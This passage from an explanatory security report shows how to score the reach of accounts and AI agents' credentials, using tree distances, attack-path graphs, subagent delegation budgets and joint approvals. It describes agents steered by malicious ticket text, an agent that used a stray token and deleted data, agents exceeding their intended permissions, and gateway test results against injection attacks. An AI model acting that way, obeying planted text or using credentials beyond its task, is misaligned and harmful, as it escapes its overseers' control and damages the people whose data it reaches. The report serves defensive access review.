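This distance is an ultrametric, which means that no detour can shorten the largest gap. For any three points x, y and z:

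distance(x, z) ≤ the larger of distance(x, y) and distance(y, z)

Unlike a drive between two cities, the distance between two resources cannot be split into two shorter steps by stopping at a third. Going from the customer database to payroll by way of the source code takes steps of 1/8 and 1/2. The larger step is as long as the direct distance because every route from Technology to Business crosses the root.

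Because of this property, a program can find the two permissions that are furthest apart by picking any one permission and measuring from it to all the others. For an account with 1,000 permissions, this takes 999 comparisons instead of 499,500.

### From distance to blast radius

Parisel multiplies the base distance by an impact of 1 or 2:

distance between two permissions = impact ÷ 2^(2d+1)

The impact depends on whichever of the two permissions applies higher in the tree. The impact is 2 if the account can both read and write at that depth or holds a wildcard (a permission for every operation) there, and 1 if it can only read or only write. The formula leaves out lesser permissions, such as listing file names. An account's blast radius is the greatest distance between any two of its permissions.

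An account with one permission has no pair to measure, so Parisel uses the depth of the place where that permission applies as d. Permission to write to everything in a management group at depth 3 therefore scores 1/2^7, or about 0.008. Without this rule, an account with a single permission over the whole tenant would score zero. The rule also gives permission to read the Production folder the same score as separate permissions to read the two subscriptions inside it.

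Scores range from 0 for an account with no data permissions to 1 for an account that can read and write on both sides of the root.

In the example company, the deployment account can read and change the customer database and the backups. These two resources meet at depth 2 and the impact is 2, so the account's blast radius is 2/32, or about 0.06. A new reporting tool can read the customer database and payroll but change neither. Those resources meet at depth 0 and the impact is 1, so the tool's blast radius is 1/2. Each account reaches two resources. The deployment account has the higher weighted score, 20 against 15, but the reporting tool's distance-based blast radius is eight times as large.

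### Why spread might matter

Parisel argues that companies draw these boundaries for a reason. The boundaries separate live systems from test systems, European data from data held elsewhere, and, in banks, departments that the law forbids from sharing information. An account with permissions on both sides of such a boundary can leak or falsify data on both sides, and may be able to move data between them. It may also be in use beyond its original purpose, for example if somebody created it for one department and then lent it to another.

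Attackers have used forgotten access of this kind. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how a state-backed group found and took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. A test application has no obvious need for such access, and a score based on spread is meant to flag such accounts for review.

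But some accounts need broad permissions to do their jobs. A backup service has to read data from every department, and so does a tool that searches for leaked passwords. The score can't distinguish them from an account that has accumulated permissions by accident. It's also not a very good measure of whether an account can carry data between resources, which requires read access to one and write access to the other. The reporting tool, for example, can't write anywhere.

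The paper contains worked examples but no evaluation. Parisel doesn't compare the scores with incidents, experts' judgements or any other measure of harm. Parisel's later paper, *A Geometry-Grounded Data Perimeter in Azure* (2025), applies the score to a sample of 1,285 service accounts, many of which tie, with 505 (39%) sharing one value. It extends the tree below subscriptions, to individual resources and their parts, but the score still has at most 22 possible values above zero.

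To break ties between accounts with the same blast radius, Parisel calculates the shortest round trip that visits all of an account's permissions. This separates some of the tied accounts, but Parisel didn't test whether those with longer trips were more dangerous.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose the company also has two documents that wouldn't matter to an intruder, a lunch menu in a subscription under Business and a public product manual in a subscription under Technology, both at depth 3.

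| What an account may do | Depth where the furthest permissions meet | Impact | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and change the customer database | 3 (one place) | 2 | 0.016 |
| Read the menu and the manual | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Read the menu, the manual and all five resources | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Read and change the menu and the manual | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Read and change everything in the tenant | 0 (one place) | 2 | 1 |

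The account that can read a menu and a manual scores 32 times as high as the one that controls the customer database because each level of the tree changes the score by a factor of four, while impact changes it by only a factor of two. The weakest permissions across a wider gap therefore always outscore the strongest ones across a narrower gap.

Permissions that lie between the two extremes do not change the score. An account that can read the menu and the manual would still score 0.5 if it gained read access to the customer database, the backups and payroll. An account that can edit two trivial documents gets the maximum score, the same as one that controls the whole tenant.

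The impact rule can even raise an account's score when the account loses access. Suppose an account has a wildcard on a management group at depth 3 and can read another group at depth 2, and their closest common ancestor is at depth 1. The read permission is higher in the tree, so the impact is 1 and the score is 1/8. If an administrator restricts the read permission to a subgroup at depth 3, the two permissions are at equal depth, so the wildcard now counts and the score doubles to 1/4.

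The same rule means the weighted distance isn't always an ultrametric, contrary to the paper. In the example above, the wildcard and the subgroup are 1/4 apart, but the group at depth 2 is only 1/8 from the wildcard and 1/32 from the subgroup. If an account held all three permissions, a program that measured only from the group at depth 2 would report half the correct blast radius.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) corrects this with a new version that gives each place in the tree a multiplier between 1 and 2 based on its sensitivity, and uses the larger multiplier for each pair. The paper proves that the resulting distance is an ultrametric. The proof requires the largest multiplier to be less than four times the smallest, so sensitivity still can't outweigh a level of the tree. The paper also applies the distance to AI agents that can influence one another.

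Parisel acknowledges that the new distance "is not an operation-severity metric". Reading a database and deleting it are zero distance apart because both happen in the same place. The 2026 version also drops the rule for single permissions, so an agent with one permission scores zero. The score for full control of the customer database would therefore fall from 0.016 under the original formula to zero, while reading the menu and the manual would still score at least 0.5.

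### Rearranging the folders

The score depends on a tree that the organisation can rearrange. If the example company puts a new management group directly under the root and moves Technology and Business into it, everything below is one level deeper. The reporting tool's score falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and the deployment account's also falls by a factor of four, although neither account has lost any access. Azure allows six levels of management groups and the company has two, so it could add four empty levels and divide these scores by 256.

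Most of the ranking would stay the same, since every distance between two subscriptions shrinks equally. A security team could still use the scores to decide which accounts to review first, but it couldn't compare them with another company's scores or with its own from before the change.

Parisel's tool, Silhouette, also lets users define alternative trees, for instance to represent a merger or a reorganisation. For each pair of permissions, it uses the shortest distance in any of the trees. An alternative tree can lower the scores but never raise them, and Parisel notes that the combined distance may no longer be an ultrametric.

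Moving a subscription can raise an account's score for a good reason. Suppose the company moves its backups out of Production and into a new management group directly under the root. The deployment account has its own permissions on both subscriptions, so it keeps its access to both, and its score rises from about 0.06 to 1. Accounts whose access to the backups came only from Production lose it, because a subscription inherits access from its parent, as Microsoft's *Manage your Azure subscriptions at scale with management groups* explains. The backups may well be safer, but the deployment account's new score is still informative because the account now crosses a boundary the company deliberately drew.

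Sometimes the boundary is a default that nobody chose. Azure places new subscriptions directly under the root unless configured otherwise. A developer's test subscription that nobody has moved under Technology is therefore as far from the rest of Technology as payroll is, and any account that can read both the test subscription and the rest of Technology scores at least 0.5.

### From granted permissions to reachable ones

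In the example company, an employee has no data permissions and scores zero, although the employee's credential can reach every resource through the support agent. The identity administrator may also score zero. According to Microsoft's documentation, nobody has access to the root management group by default, but the most powerful administrators can give themselves that access and then assign any role to anyone. Until they do, they may have no data permissions.

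The remedy is to apply the same formula to everything an account can reach in the attack-path graph. The next table assumes that an account can both read and change each resource it reaches, and that the identity administrator hasn't yet claimed any data permissions.

| Starting account | Granted permissions only | Reachable set | Reachable set, D → T removed | Weighted score, D → T removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
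| U1 to U5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| A, support agent | 0.016 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| M, developer | 0.016 | 1 | 0.25 | 23 |
| B, build agent | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 20 |
| D, deployment account | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 20 |
| H, clerk | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 5 |
| T, identity administrator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 29 |

With every arrow in place, every account except the clerk's scores 1, so distance can't be used to rank them. Any path to an identity administrator crosses the root, so in a directory where most users have such a path, most would get the maximum score.

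After the company removes D → T, the support agent and the developer have nearly equal weighted scores but very different distances. The agent scores 24 and the developer 23, because the agent also reaches the support tickets, which have a weight of 1. The tickets are under Business, so reaching them makes the agent's distance four times the developer's. An intruder who controls the agent could copy customer records into tickets that support staff read every day, which the developer's credential doesn't allow. But this hardly makes the agent's credential four times as dangerous. The weighted score is the better guide to how much the company could lose, and the distance shows which internal boundaries an intruder could cross. A team could report both for the same reachable set.

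Attack paths can also lead out of the tree. In Microsoft's identity system, a company can create identities for many AI agents from one template, called a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can use every agent identity based on it, even those in other organisations' tenants. Two tenants share no folder, so the formula gives no distance between them, but a count can include the resources in both.

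## Scoring the credential of an AI agent

An employee's password is a simple starting point for a forward search because the same person usually logs in, owns the account that acts and decides what to do. An AI agent may divide these roles among three principals. In the example company, employee U1 invokes the support agent A, which acts with the credentials of its developer, M. M also wrote the agent's instructions, but if a colleague later rewrites them, the invoker, the acting identity and the author are three different people.

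A's own permissions cover only the support tickets, so they are a poor guide to what somebody could do with it. A security team needs to know which credentials the agent can use and who can influence how it uses them.

### Identity transitions in Microsoft's agents

In July 2026, SpecterOps announced a preview of the BloodHound Enterprise extension that Shamir describes. The extension adds AI agents from Entra, Microsoft's cloud identity service, to the graph of a company's other accounts and resources. Much of its value is in finding identity transitions, like the one from the support agent to its maker. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) notes that different teams often own the settings that combine into such a path, so each team may see nothing wrong.

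The simplest case is the arrow from A to M, where the agent uses its maker's credentials for every caller. Microsoft lets administrators require the caller's credentials instead, so the agent can do for callers only what they have permission to do themselves. In the example, this removes A → M and cuts the agent's score from 29 to 1. But the requirement applies immediately to every agent it covers, and agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because no user is there to sign in. A company that relies on an overnight agent may therefore keep the maker's credentials.

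Some agents let anyone with the link use them without signing in. If such an agent has its maker's credentials, a stranger may reach systems that normally require a login. Shamir calls this an anonymous-to-authenticated bridge. The company may have good reasons for making an agent public and for giving it its maker's credentials, but doing both is dangerous.

If the example company made A public, its tier-zero exposure would stay at 90%, because strangers don't have company accounts. Yet anyone with the link would have a route to the identity administrator. Microsoft (2026) has previewed a control that restricts which login methods makers can choose and can require a Microsoft login.

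An agent may also hand work to a flow, an automated sequence of steps in Microsoft's Power Automate. A flow can contain saved connections that log in under an identity unrelated to the caller's, and it can start other flows with their own connections. The system may then allow an action without considering the original caller's identity. If A used M's credentials only through such a flow, A's own connections would look harmless, but A would still reach just as much.

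### One blueprint, many agents

Semperis, an identity-security company, explains that the agent identities Entra creates from a blueprint have no passwords, certificates or secrets of their own. They all depend on the blueprint's credential, so a search for what a thief could reach should start with that credential.

Datadog Security Labs reports that one blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant. Each agent identity can also have a user account with a mailbox and Teams access, for a total of up to 500 identities per tenant, compared with one for an ordinary Entra application. Each identity can have its own permissions, so the blueprint's reach can grow whenever someone assigns one of its agents a new task.

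Suppose the example company removes A → M and creates a payroll assistant from the same blueprint as A, the support agent. The support agent reaches the tickets (weight 1) and the payroll assistant reaches payroll (weight 5), so the blueprint's credential scores 6. If each agent had its own blueprint, a thief would need two credentials to reach both resources.

Microsoft doesn't allow agents to hold some of the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator, which controls the whole tenant. But according to Datadog, agents can still hold roles that administer a company's email or its software-development service, and one permission still open to them can lead to the takeover of a Global Administrator's account. A blueprint can therefore lie on a path to tier zero even though its agents can't be Global Administrators.

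Anyone with the AI Administrator role can take over any agent identity in the tenant and any blueprint, along with the blueprint's agents in other tenants. Semperis tested 17 operations and got the same result each time for this role as for Agent ID Administrator, the role intended to control agent identities. More people may therefore control the blueprints than their job titles suggest, since "AI Administrator" sounds like a role for running Microsoft's AI services. An accurate graph needs arrows from these administrators to every blueprint.

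### A scoring procedure

A security team can score an agent in five steps:

1. List every credential the agent can use, and the services on which each one works. Include the agent's own credential, its maker's, those saved in the flows it starts, and any in files or settings it can read. If it acts with its callers' credentials, include those too.
2. Search forward from all of these credentials together. List separately what they allow someone to read, alter and destroy.
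3. List everyone who can invoke the agent, everyone who can edit it, and everyone who can steer it some other way, such as by writing text that it will read.
4. For each possible invoker, compare what that person can reach alone with what they can reach through the agent.
5. Report these results separately.

In this example, the support agent has its own credential and M's, which is assumed to cover everything M can do. Jarmak warns that a list of the agent's tools will miss some of its authority. An agent that can't delete a backup directly might still be able to delete it by taking on an administrator's role, retrieving a stored token, or calling a more powerful service.

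With every arrow in place, the forward search reaches the identity administrator, who can obtain any kind of access to all five resources, so the lists for reading, altering and destroying each have five entries. The lists differ once the company removes D → T. Suppose that only the identity administrator and the deployment account can delete anything. Someone with A's credentials can then read and alter the tickets, the source code, the customer database and the backups, but can destroy only the database and the backups.

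The five employees can invoke A, and M can edit it, although the example graph omits the arrow from M to A. Other people may also be able to steer A. For example, if the company turns customers' emails into support tickets, any customer can write text that A reads and might follow as an instruction. The list of people who can steer A should also include anyone who can take over the account of someone already on it. A backward search through the graph will find them.

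For the comparison in step 4, let BR(u) be the weighted score for invoker u, as before. Let BR′(u) be the same score after deleting the agent from the graph.

gain(u) = BR(u) − BR′(u)

| Starting point | Score without A | Score with A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| An anonymous caller, if A is public | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| H, if allowed to invoke A | 5 | 29 | 24 |
| M | 29 | 29 | 0 |

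U1 has no direct permission on any resource but reaches all five through A. An agent is supposed to provide some gain, and 1 of U1's 29 points comes from the help with tickets that employees are meant to get. The other 28 come from access that nobody meant to give an employee. Removing A → M lowers U1's gain to 1.

If A used its callers' credentials, its reach would depend on who was using it. It would gain no extra permissions from an ordinary employee, but it could reach everything when the identity administrator used it. Someone who had edited A's instructions could wait for the administrator to use it. The company would therefore need to search from A's most powerful user as well as from its typical one.

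The final report on A would give a reach of five resources, a list of five invokers and one editor, a note on who can write tickets, and a maximum gain of 29. A single score would not show whether the problem was the credentials or the people who can steer the agent, and those need different fixes.

### Stolen, steered and misbehaving agents

An agent's tools are the functions its software lets it call, such as one that searches support tickets. These tools can allow much less than the agent's credentials do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that logs in to GitHub with an older, broad kind of access token. The token gives the agent roughly 40 tools for working on any repository its user can access, and 16 of them can make changes. If an administrator switched off those 16 tools, the token would still carry permission to write.

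Suppose A has one tool that reads and updates tickets and another that reads the source code with M's credentials. Its worst case depends on what goes wrong:

- **A thief copies the credentials.** The thief doesn't need A's tools and can use the credentials for anything they allow. The limit is everything reachable from them, which is all five resources, for a score of 29.
- **An outsider steers the agent.** A malicious ticket can make A do only what its tools allow. The limit is a search that starts at A and follows only the arrows its tools can carry out. The outsider can read and alter the tickets and read the source code, for a score of 4.
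- **The agent misbehaves.** A has the same tools as before, so the search again gives 4. But A may find routes that nobody recorded, which makes 4 a minimum.

A small change to a steered agent's tools can greatly change the limit on what it can reach. Suppose the build agent's instructions are stored with the source code, and the company lets the second tool edit that code. An outsider could then use A to change those instructions. The search would continue through the build agent and the deployment account to the identity administrator, so this one permission would raise the score from 4 to 29.

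The PocketOS deletion shows how a misbehaving agent can go beyond the recorded paths. That agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task and had the means to use it. If somebody had left the deployment account's key in the example company's source code, A could read it. A couldn't log in with the key using its two tools, but it could copy the key into a ticket, where anyone reading the ticket could use it.

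A cautious upper limit on what a misbehaving agent can reach is everything a thief could reach with its credentials, plus whatever any stray credentials within its reach would open. An agent that can run arbitrary commands comes close to that limit because it can write its own requests instead of relying on a fixed set of tools. An outsider who steers the agent might also tell it to look for stray credentials, so the agent's score of 4 is only as reliable as the company's own search for them.

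| A's credentials and tools | Thief | Outsider steering A | A misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has M's credentials, can edit the source code | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Has M's credentials, can only read the source code | 29 | 4 | 4 or more |
| Has only its own credential, can use only tickets | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

Restricting the tools helps against an outsider and a misbehaving agent but not against a thief. Taking away M's credentials helps in all three cases. The 2026 paper *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues more generally for giving an agent only the credentials its current task needs, because nobody can misuse a credential that the agent never received. That holds however capable the agent becomes, but it doesn't cover credentials that somebody has left where the agent can find them.

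### Why a well-behaved agent gets the same score

An agent whose credentials open everything scores 29 even if it has never tried to do harm. Its intentions are irrelevant if a thief copies the credentials, because the thief isn't using the agent. If an outsider steers the agent, the outsider supplies the harmful intention. An agent can also cause damage while trying to help, as the one at PocketOS did. Jarmak likewise points out that telling an agent not to delete anything changes its instructions but not what it can reach.

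An agent's good behaviour should be counted in its probability of compromise. In the earlier example, A had a 1% chance of compromise and a worst case of 29, so it contributed 0.01 × 29 = 0.29 to the expected blast radius. If better training halved that chance, A's contribution would fall to 0.145, but its worst case would still be 29. A company choosing between two agents with the same permissions should prefer the more reliable one, but it can't use the worst-case score to tell which one that is.

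The probability is hard to estimate. Jarmak cites a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that tested 20 combinations of models and the software around them on 328 tasks with planted hazards. Warning signs of unsafe behaviour appeared in 68% of the 6,560 runs. The rate varied with the combination and with how the agent encountered the hazard, so a company can't assume its own agent has the same rate.

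Agents also use more power than they need even when no hazard has been planted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. These rates may change whenever a company switches models, but an agent's permissions stay the same until somebody edits them.

### What the extension leaves out

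SpecterOps' extension doesn't yet include every relationship that could extend an agent's reach. According to Shamir, it leaves these out until SpecterOps can collect and confirm them reliably:

- who else can use a shared connection
- which identities a connection gives access to
- who may run a flow without being able to edit it
- several relationships in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications

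Support for Foundry's own agents and for links from one agent to another is also still in development, so a company that builds most of its agents in Foundry would get a very incomplete graph.

These gaps can change a score a lot. Suppose A uses M's credentials through a flow, and the graph has no arrow from the flow's connection to M. The search from A stops at the connection, and A scores 1 instead of 29. Datadog identifies a similar problem with permissions that agents inherit from a blueprint. These permissions don't appear on the agent identities, so a tool that checks only those identities will miss them.

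Missing arrows can therefore make the extension undercount reachable resources. The arrows it does include can overstate an invoker's power, because the agent may refuse a request or have no tool for it. Shamir leaves out unconfirmed relationships because a graph is useful only if its arrows have a defensible meaning. This rule is sensible for choosing repairs, since a false arrow could lead an administrator to try to close a route that doesn't exist, but it also means that a low score isn't good evidence that an agent is safe.

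### Figures from real organisations

Several companies published figures on agents' permissions in 2026, but none of the studies described here follows attack paths from each agent to the resources it could reach. Opsin, which sells software for governing workplace AI, comes closest. Barchart's *Opsin Labs Report* (2026) describes an analysis of live corporate systems in eight industries between March 2025 and June 2026. The systems averaged one agent per employee, counting drafts, and employees without an engineering background were building 67% of the agents.

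AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, explains that the study's headline figure covers only agents that organisations had given more than the default access. Of these, 60% had "allow-all" access instead of permissions chosen for their task. AlgeriaTech doesn't give the number of organisations or the share of agents with more than the default access. If that share were one in ten, the 60% would amount to 6% of all agents. The study measured the permissions granted to agents, so an agent like A, whose danger comes from its maker's other accounts, could look harmless.

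A much larger study concerns people, but its results matter for agents that use their makers' credentials. Oso, which sells software for controlling permissions, and the data-security company Cyera analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports that 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days, and that 31% of workers could modify or delete data. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) adds that in many organisations about 5% of users were administrators, but in some nearly 30% were. The worst damage such an agent can do may therefore depend heavily on which employee built it.

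Oso also contrasts the 9% of records that workers opened with the 100% that an agent could open using the same permissions, and labels the comparison illustrative. A thief with the worker's password could open the same records, so this exposure isn't unique to agents. An agent adds a new risk when it lets other people use those permissions.

The remaining figures come from surveys, which record what respondents believe. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. Cequence, a security company, paid for the survey, in which 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Now Touch Twice the Data Anyone Approved* reports on 1Password's survey of 1,000 security and engineering professionals. The "twice" in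 its title is an average of respondents' answers, not a measurement from access logs.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey paid for by the AI-security company Zenity, 53% of organisations said an agent had exceeded its intended permissions. Unless those agents broke through a technical control, the systems had permitted the actions, and the agents exceeded only what the organisation thought they could do.

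## Delegation chains and agents acting together

An AI agent can start other agents, called subagents, and give them parts of its job. The example company's support agent might have one subagent search old tickets and another read the source code. Each subagent is a new principal that a thief or a malicious ticket could take control of, so the company needs to know each subagent's blast radius as well as the parent agent's.

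A subagent with a narrow job can still have broad permissions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three AI coding tools, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that subagents inherit their parent's permissions. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 actions an agent might take, such as deleting a file outside its workspace. In OpenCode, another coding tool, the main agent could take 537 of these actions alone, and so could a subagent meant only to explore the code. Gemini CLI's Investigator subagent, by contrast, could only read.

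### Budgets that shrink along a chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a stricter way to hand over authority, in which a gateway outside the AI models checks every action. At each handover, the gateway works out the subagent's scope, meaning the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use. This scope includes only what is both in the parent's scope and on an allowlist for the subagent's role.

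The gateway also keeps a budget. Using a resource r reduces the budget by blast(r), a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how many people and systems the resource affects, how hard the damage is to reverse, and how sensitive the data are. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.88 for a production database.

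Let p₀ be the person who sets the task, p₁ the first agent, p₂ its subagent, and so on. Let R(pᵢ) be the resources in pᵢ's scope. The maximal blast radius is a set of resources:

BR_max(pᵢ) = every r in R(pᵢ) with blast(r) ≤ budget ceiling of pᵢ − budget already spent

The theorem, which Muruaga calls blast radius monotonicity, is that this set never grows along the chain:

BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁)

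A subagent cannot reach any resource that its parent cannot reach. Its scope is part of its parent's, so it has no additional resources. Its budget ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and everything its parent has already used counts against that ceiling, so it has no more budget left than its parent does. The same argument applies at every handover.

The theorem allows the set to stay the same size, but by default Muruaga cuts the ceiling to 70% of its previous value at each delegation. If the first agent has a ceiling of 1 and no agent has spent anything, its subagent has 0.7 and can no longer use the customer record or the production database. The next subagent has 0.49, which still covers the team document, and the one after that has 0.34, which covers only the calendar entry.

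The proof depends on three assumptions:

- Every action goes through the gateway, and no attacker controls the gateway.
- A resource costs the same for every principal in the chain.
- The parent's spending always counts against the subagent.

The third has to cover spending after the handover. Suppose a parent with a budget of 1 starts a subagent with 0.7 and then spends 0.5 itself. If the gateway doesn't update the subagent's record, the parent has 0.5 left and the subagent still has 0.7. A resource that costs 0.6 is then in the subagent's set but not in the parent's.

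### Subagents that share a budget

The theorem compares a subagent with its parent but not with its siblings. If a parent with 0.5 left in its budget starts two subagents and the gateway gives each its own record, each can spend 0.5. Both satisfy the theorem, but together they can spend twice what the parent had. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the budgets of concurrent subagents total no more than the parent has left. It also requires that a subagent's authority expire no later than its parent's.

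Workers may overspend a budget even when it is divided correctly. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to make two payments and lets each of two workers make one. The second worker makes its payment. The first sends its request, but the reply gets lost, so the system treats the payment as failed and returns the money to the agent. The second worker spends that money too, and then the first worker's payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments when only two were allowed.

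Zhu and Wang address this by treating a payment as spent until the payment system confirms whether it happened. If nobody can establish the outcome, the payment permanently counts as spent. This can leave some of the budget unused, but a lost message can't create extra spending power.

### How Muruaga tested the scheme

Muruaga tested the program on 99 delegation chains of two to eight handovers. It gave the expected answer every time, allowing 23 chains and blocking 76. Muruaga wrote the tests, which check that the code follows the rules. They can't show whether a real company would set its scopes and costs correctly.

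The larger tests mostly concern other parts of the scheme. The gateway can forbid combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an email outside the company. It can also block actions that don't fit the task the user declared. Muruaga tested these rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging systems. The test inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate step, as though the attacker had taken over the model, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

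| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the system | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Altering records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of 609 attacks, 18 succeeded despite the gateway. Fourteen of these used the same type of action as the user's own task, so the gateway couldn't distinguish the two. With the gateway, the agents also completed 8.6 percentage points fewer of their users' tasks when a simulated person could approve the actions that needed approval, and 13.9 points fewer when nobody could.

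On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But 60% of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm got through, because each needed only one permitted action. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the rules, 40% of the data thefts succeeded. So a company that overlooks one dangerous combination could lose much of the protection.

### Reach beyond the granted scope

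R(pᵢ) contains the resources that the subagent may request from the gateway, but the subagent can sometimes reach far more. Suppose the support agent may edit the source code and gives a subagent only that permission, so the subagent's scope has a weight of 3. If the build agent's instructions are stored with the code, whoever steers the subagent can rewrite those instructions and again reach a score of 29, because the build agent isn't limited by the subagent's scope or budget.

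A subagent can reach more than its parent. Suppose the parent can read only tickets and source code. Its subagent is permitted to read only tickets, but it runs on a server where somebody left the deployment account's key. If the subagent can run commands there, it can use the key, even though the gateway lists only ticket access for it. A shared memory or credential store can have the same effect if the subagent can open it and the parent can't.

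The company could cover such routes by calculating R from the attack-path graph, as long as it first reduces the subagent's permissions and then searches forward from whatever remains. Crossing the identity administrator out of the parent's reachable set instead would shorten the list without closing the route.

A subagent cannot reach more than its parent if the parent also has everything the subagent starts with and can use it in at least the same ways. That includes credentials, files, memory, tools and the machine the subagent runs on. The parent can then follow any path the subagent can. This condition is harder to check than a list of permissions because it covers things that nobody granted.

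A subagent can receive information outside its own scope. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out that a parent agent can look something up and paste the result into the subagent's instructions. An attacker who takes over the subagent could then read data that the subagent had no permission to request.

Muruaga's set can also overstate the damage. Suppose a subagent has 0.5 left in its budget and is allowed to delete the customer database and the backups, and the company has set each deletion to use 0.4. The set includes both deletions because the budget covers either one, but after one deletion the subagent has only 0.1 left and can't do the other. With a budget of 0.8, the set would be the same, but the subagent could delete both and cause a permanent loss. A better worst-case score would find the most harmful combination of actions that fits within the remaining budget. That score can't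 grow along the chain either, because the parent's budget covers every combination that the subagent's does.

### A payment that needs two credentials

Limiting what each agent can do alone doesn't limit what two of them can do together. Suppose the example company adds a system for paying suppliers, R6, with a weight of 8. Agent P can propose a payment and agent Q can approve one, and neither can do anything else. Each agent scores 0 on its own because an intruder who controls only one of them can't pay anybody, but the pair scores 8 because an intruder who controls both can make payments.

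Adding the separate scores gives 0, and so does merging the two reachable sets. Merging works in an ordinary graph because every path starts at a single node, so anything an intruder can reach with two credentials is reachable with one of them alone. This fails for a payment that needs both credentials, as it did for the earlier account that required both a password and a hardware key. Separate arrows from P and Q to R6 would give each agent a score of 8, so the company needs a hypergraph, with one joint arrow from P and Q to R6.

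*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses an example with the same structure to prove that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden target together even when neither can reach it alone. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. A company therefore can't establish that the whole system is safe by checking each agent separately.

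The search needs only to add a counter for each joint arrow, starting at the number of inputs the arrow needs. Each time the search reaches one of those inputs, it lowers the counter by one, and it follows the arrow when the counter reaches zero. Starting from P alone leaves the counter at 1, so the search can't reach the payment unless it starts from both P and Q, which brings the counter to 0. The search is still fast on large graphs because it handles each node and each arrow input only once.

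Some approval rules need many joint arrows. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegations that are valid only if a minimum number of principals authorise them. If any two of five managers can approve a payment, the graph needs ten joint arrows, one for each pair.

Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools, drawn from two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several inputs together. An automatic rule identified many of these steps. The figure suggests that ordinary graphs often misrepresent how agents' tools fit together, but it doesn't measure how often two agents could combine to do something forbidden.

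Testing every group of agents would take too long, because a company with 20 agents has more than a million groups. It has only 190 pairs, so a team can start with those and then try larger groups. If agents P and Q can make a payment together, any group that contains them can too, so the team doesn't need to test those groups for that payment.

### When two approvals depend on one person

The payment rule protects the company only if P and Q are hard to capture together. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* warns that diagrams make components look more independent than they are when several share an administrator or some other point of compromise. The identity administrator could reset both agents' credentials, so a thief who reached T from one employee's password could make a payment despite the rule. If P and Q came from the same Microsoft blueprint, a thief with the blueprint's credential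 could also act as both.

Expected scores can miss this too. The measure that Taipale and Lainio use adds up the damage from single compromises, so P and Q contribute nothing to it. If each has an independent 1% chance of compromise, an intruder will control both 0.01% of the time, which adds 0.0001 × 8 = 0.0008 to the expected damage. But if one malicious invoice could steer both agents, the chance of controlling both might be close to 1% and the added damage close to 0.08, a hundred times as much.

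Chen and colleagues measured how often coding tools require a second participant. For each of 599 outcomes, they looked for the smallest groups of people and agents that could bring it about. When OpenAI's Codex was set to ask for approval, its agent could achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 only with the user. With full access, it could achieve all 599 alone. The total rose only from 597 to 599, but an attacker who steered the agent would have gained far more with full access.

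Blocking one tool may not reduce what an agent can do if another tool has the same effect. OpenCode's planning mode stops the main agent from editing files with the usual tool but still lets it run commands. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could achieve the same 537 outcomes alone in this mode as in the ordinary mode. Their method counts every reviewer as a separate participant, however careless, but they note that people accept most permission requests from agents, so a required approval may be a weak obstacle.

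### Direct and effective radius

Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* looks for dangerous groups by working out which agents can influence one another. It uses the distance between resources in a company's folder tree, and defines an agent's direct radius as the greatest distance between any two of its own permissions. The agent's effective radius also includes the permissions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

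In this model, agent U can influence agent V if U can write something that V reads or the two can exchange messages, and if the relevant permissions are also at least a chosen distance apart. For a shared file, their separation is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read.

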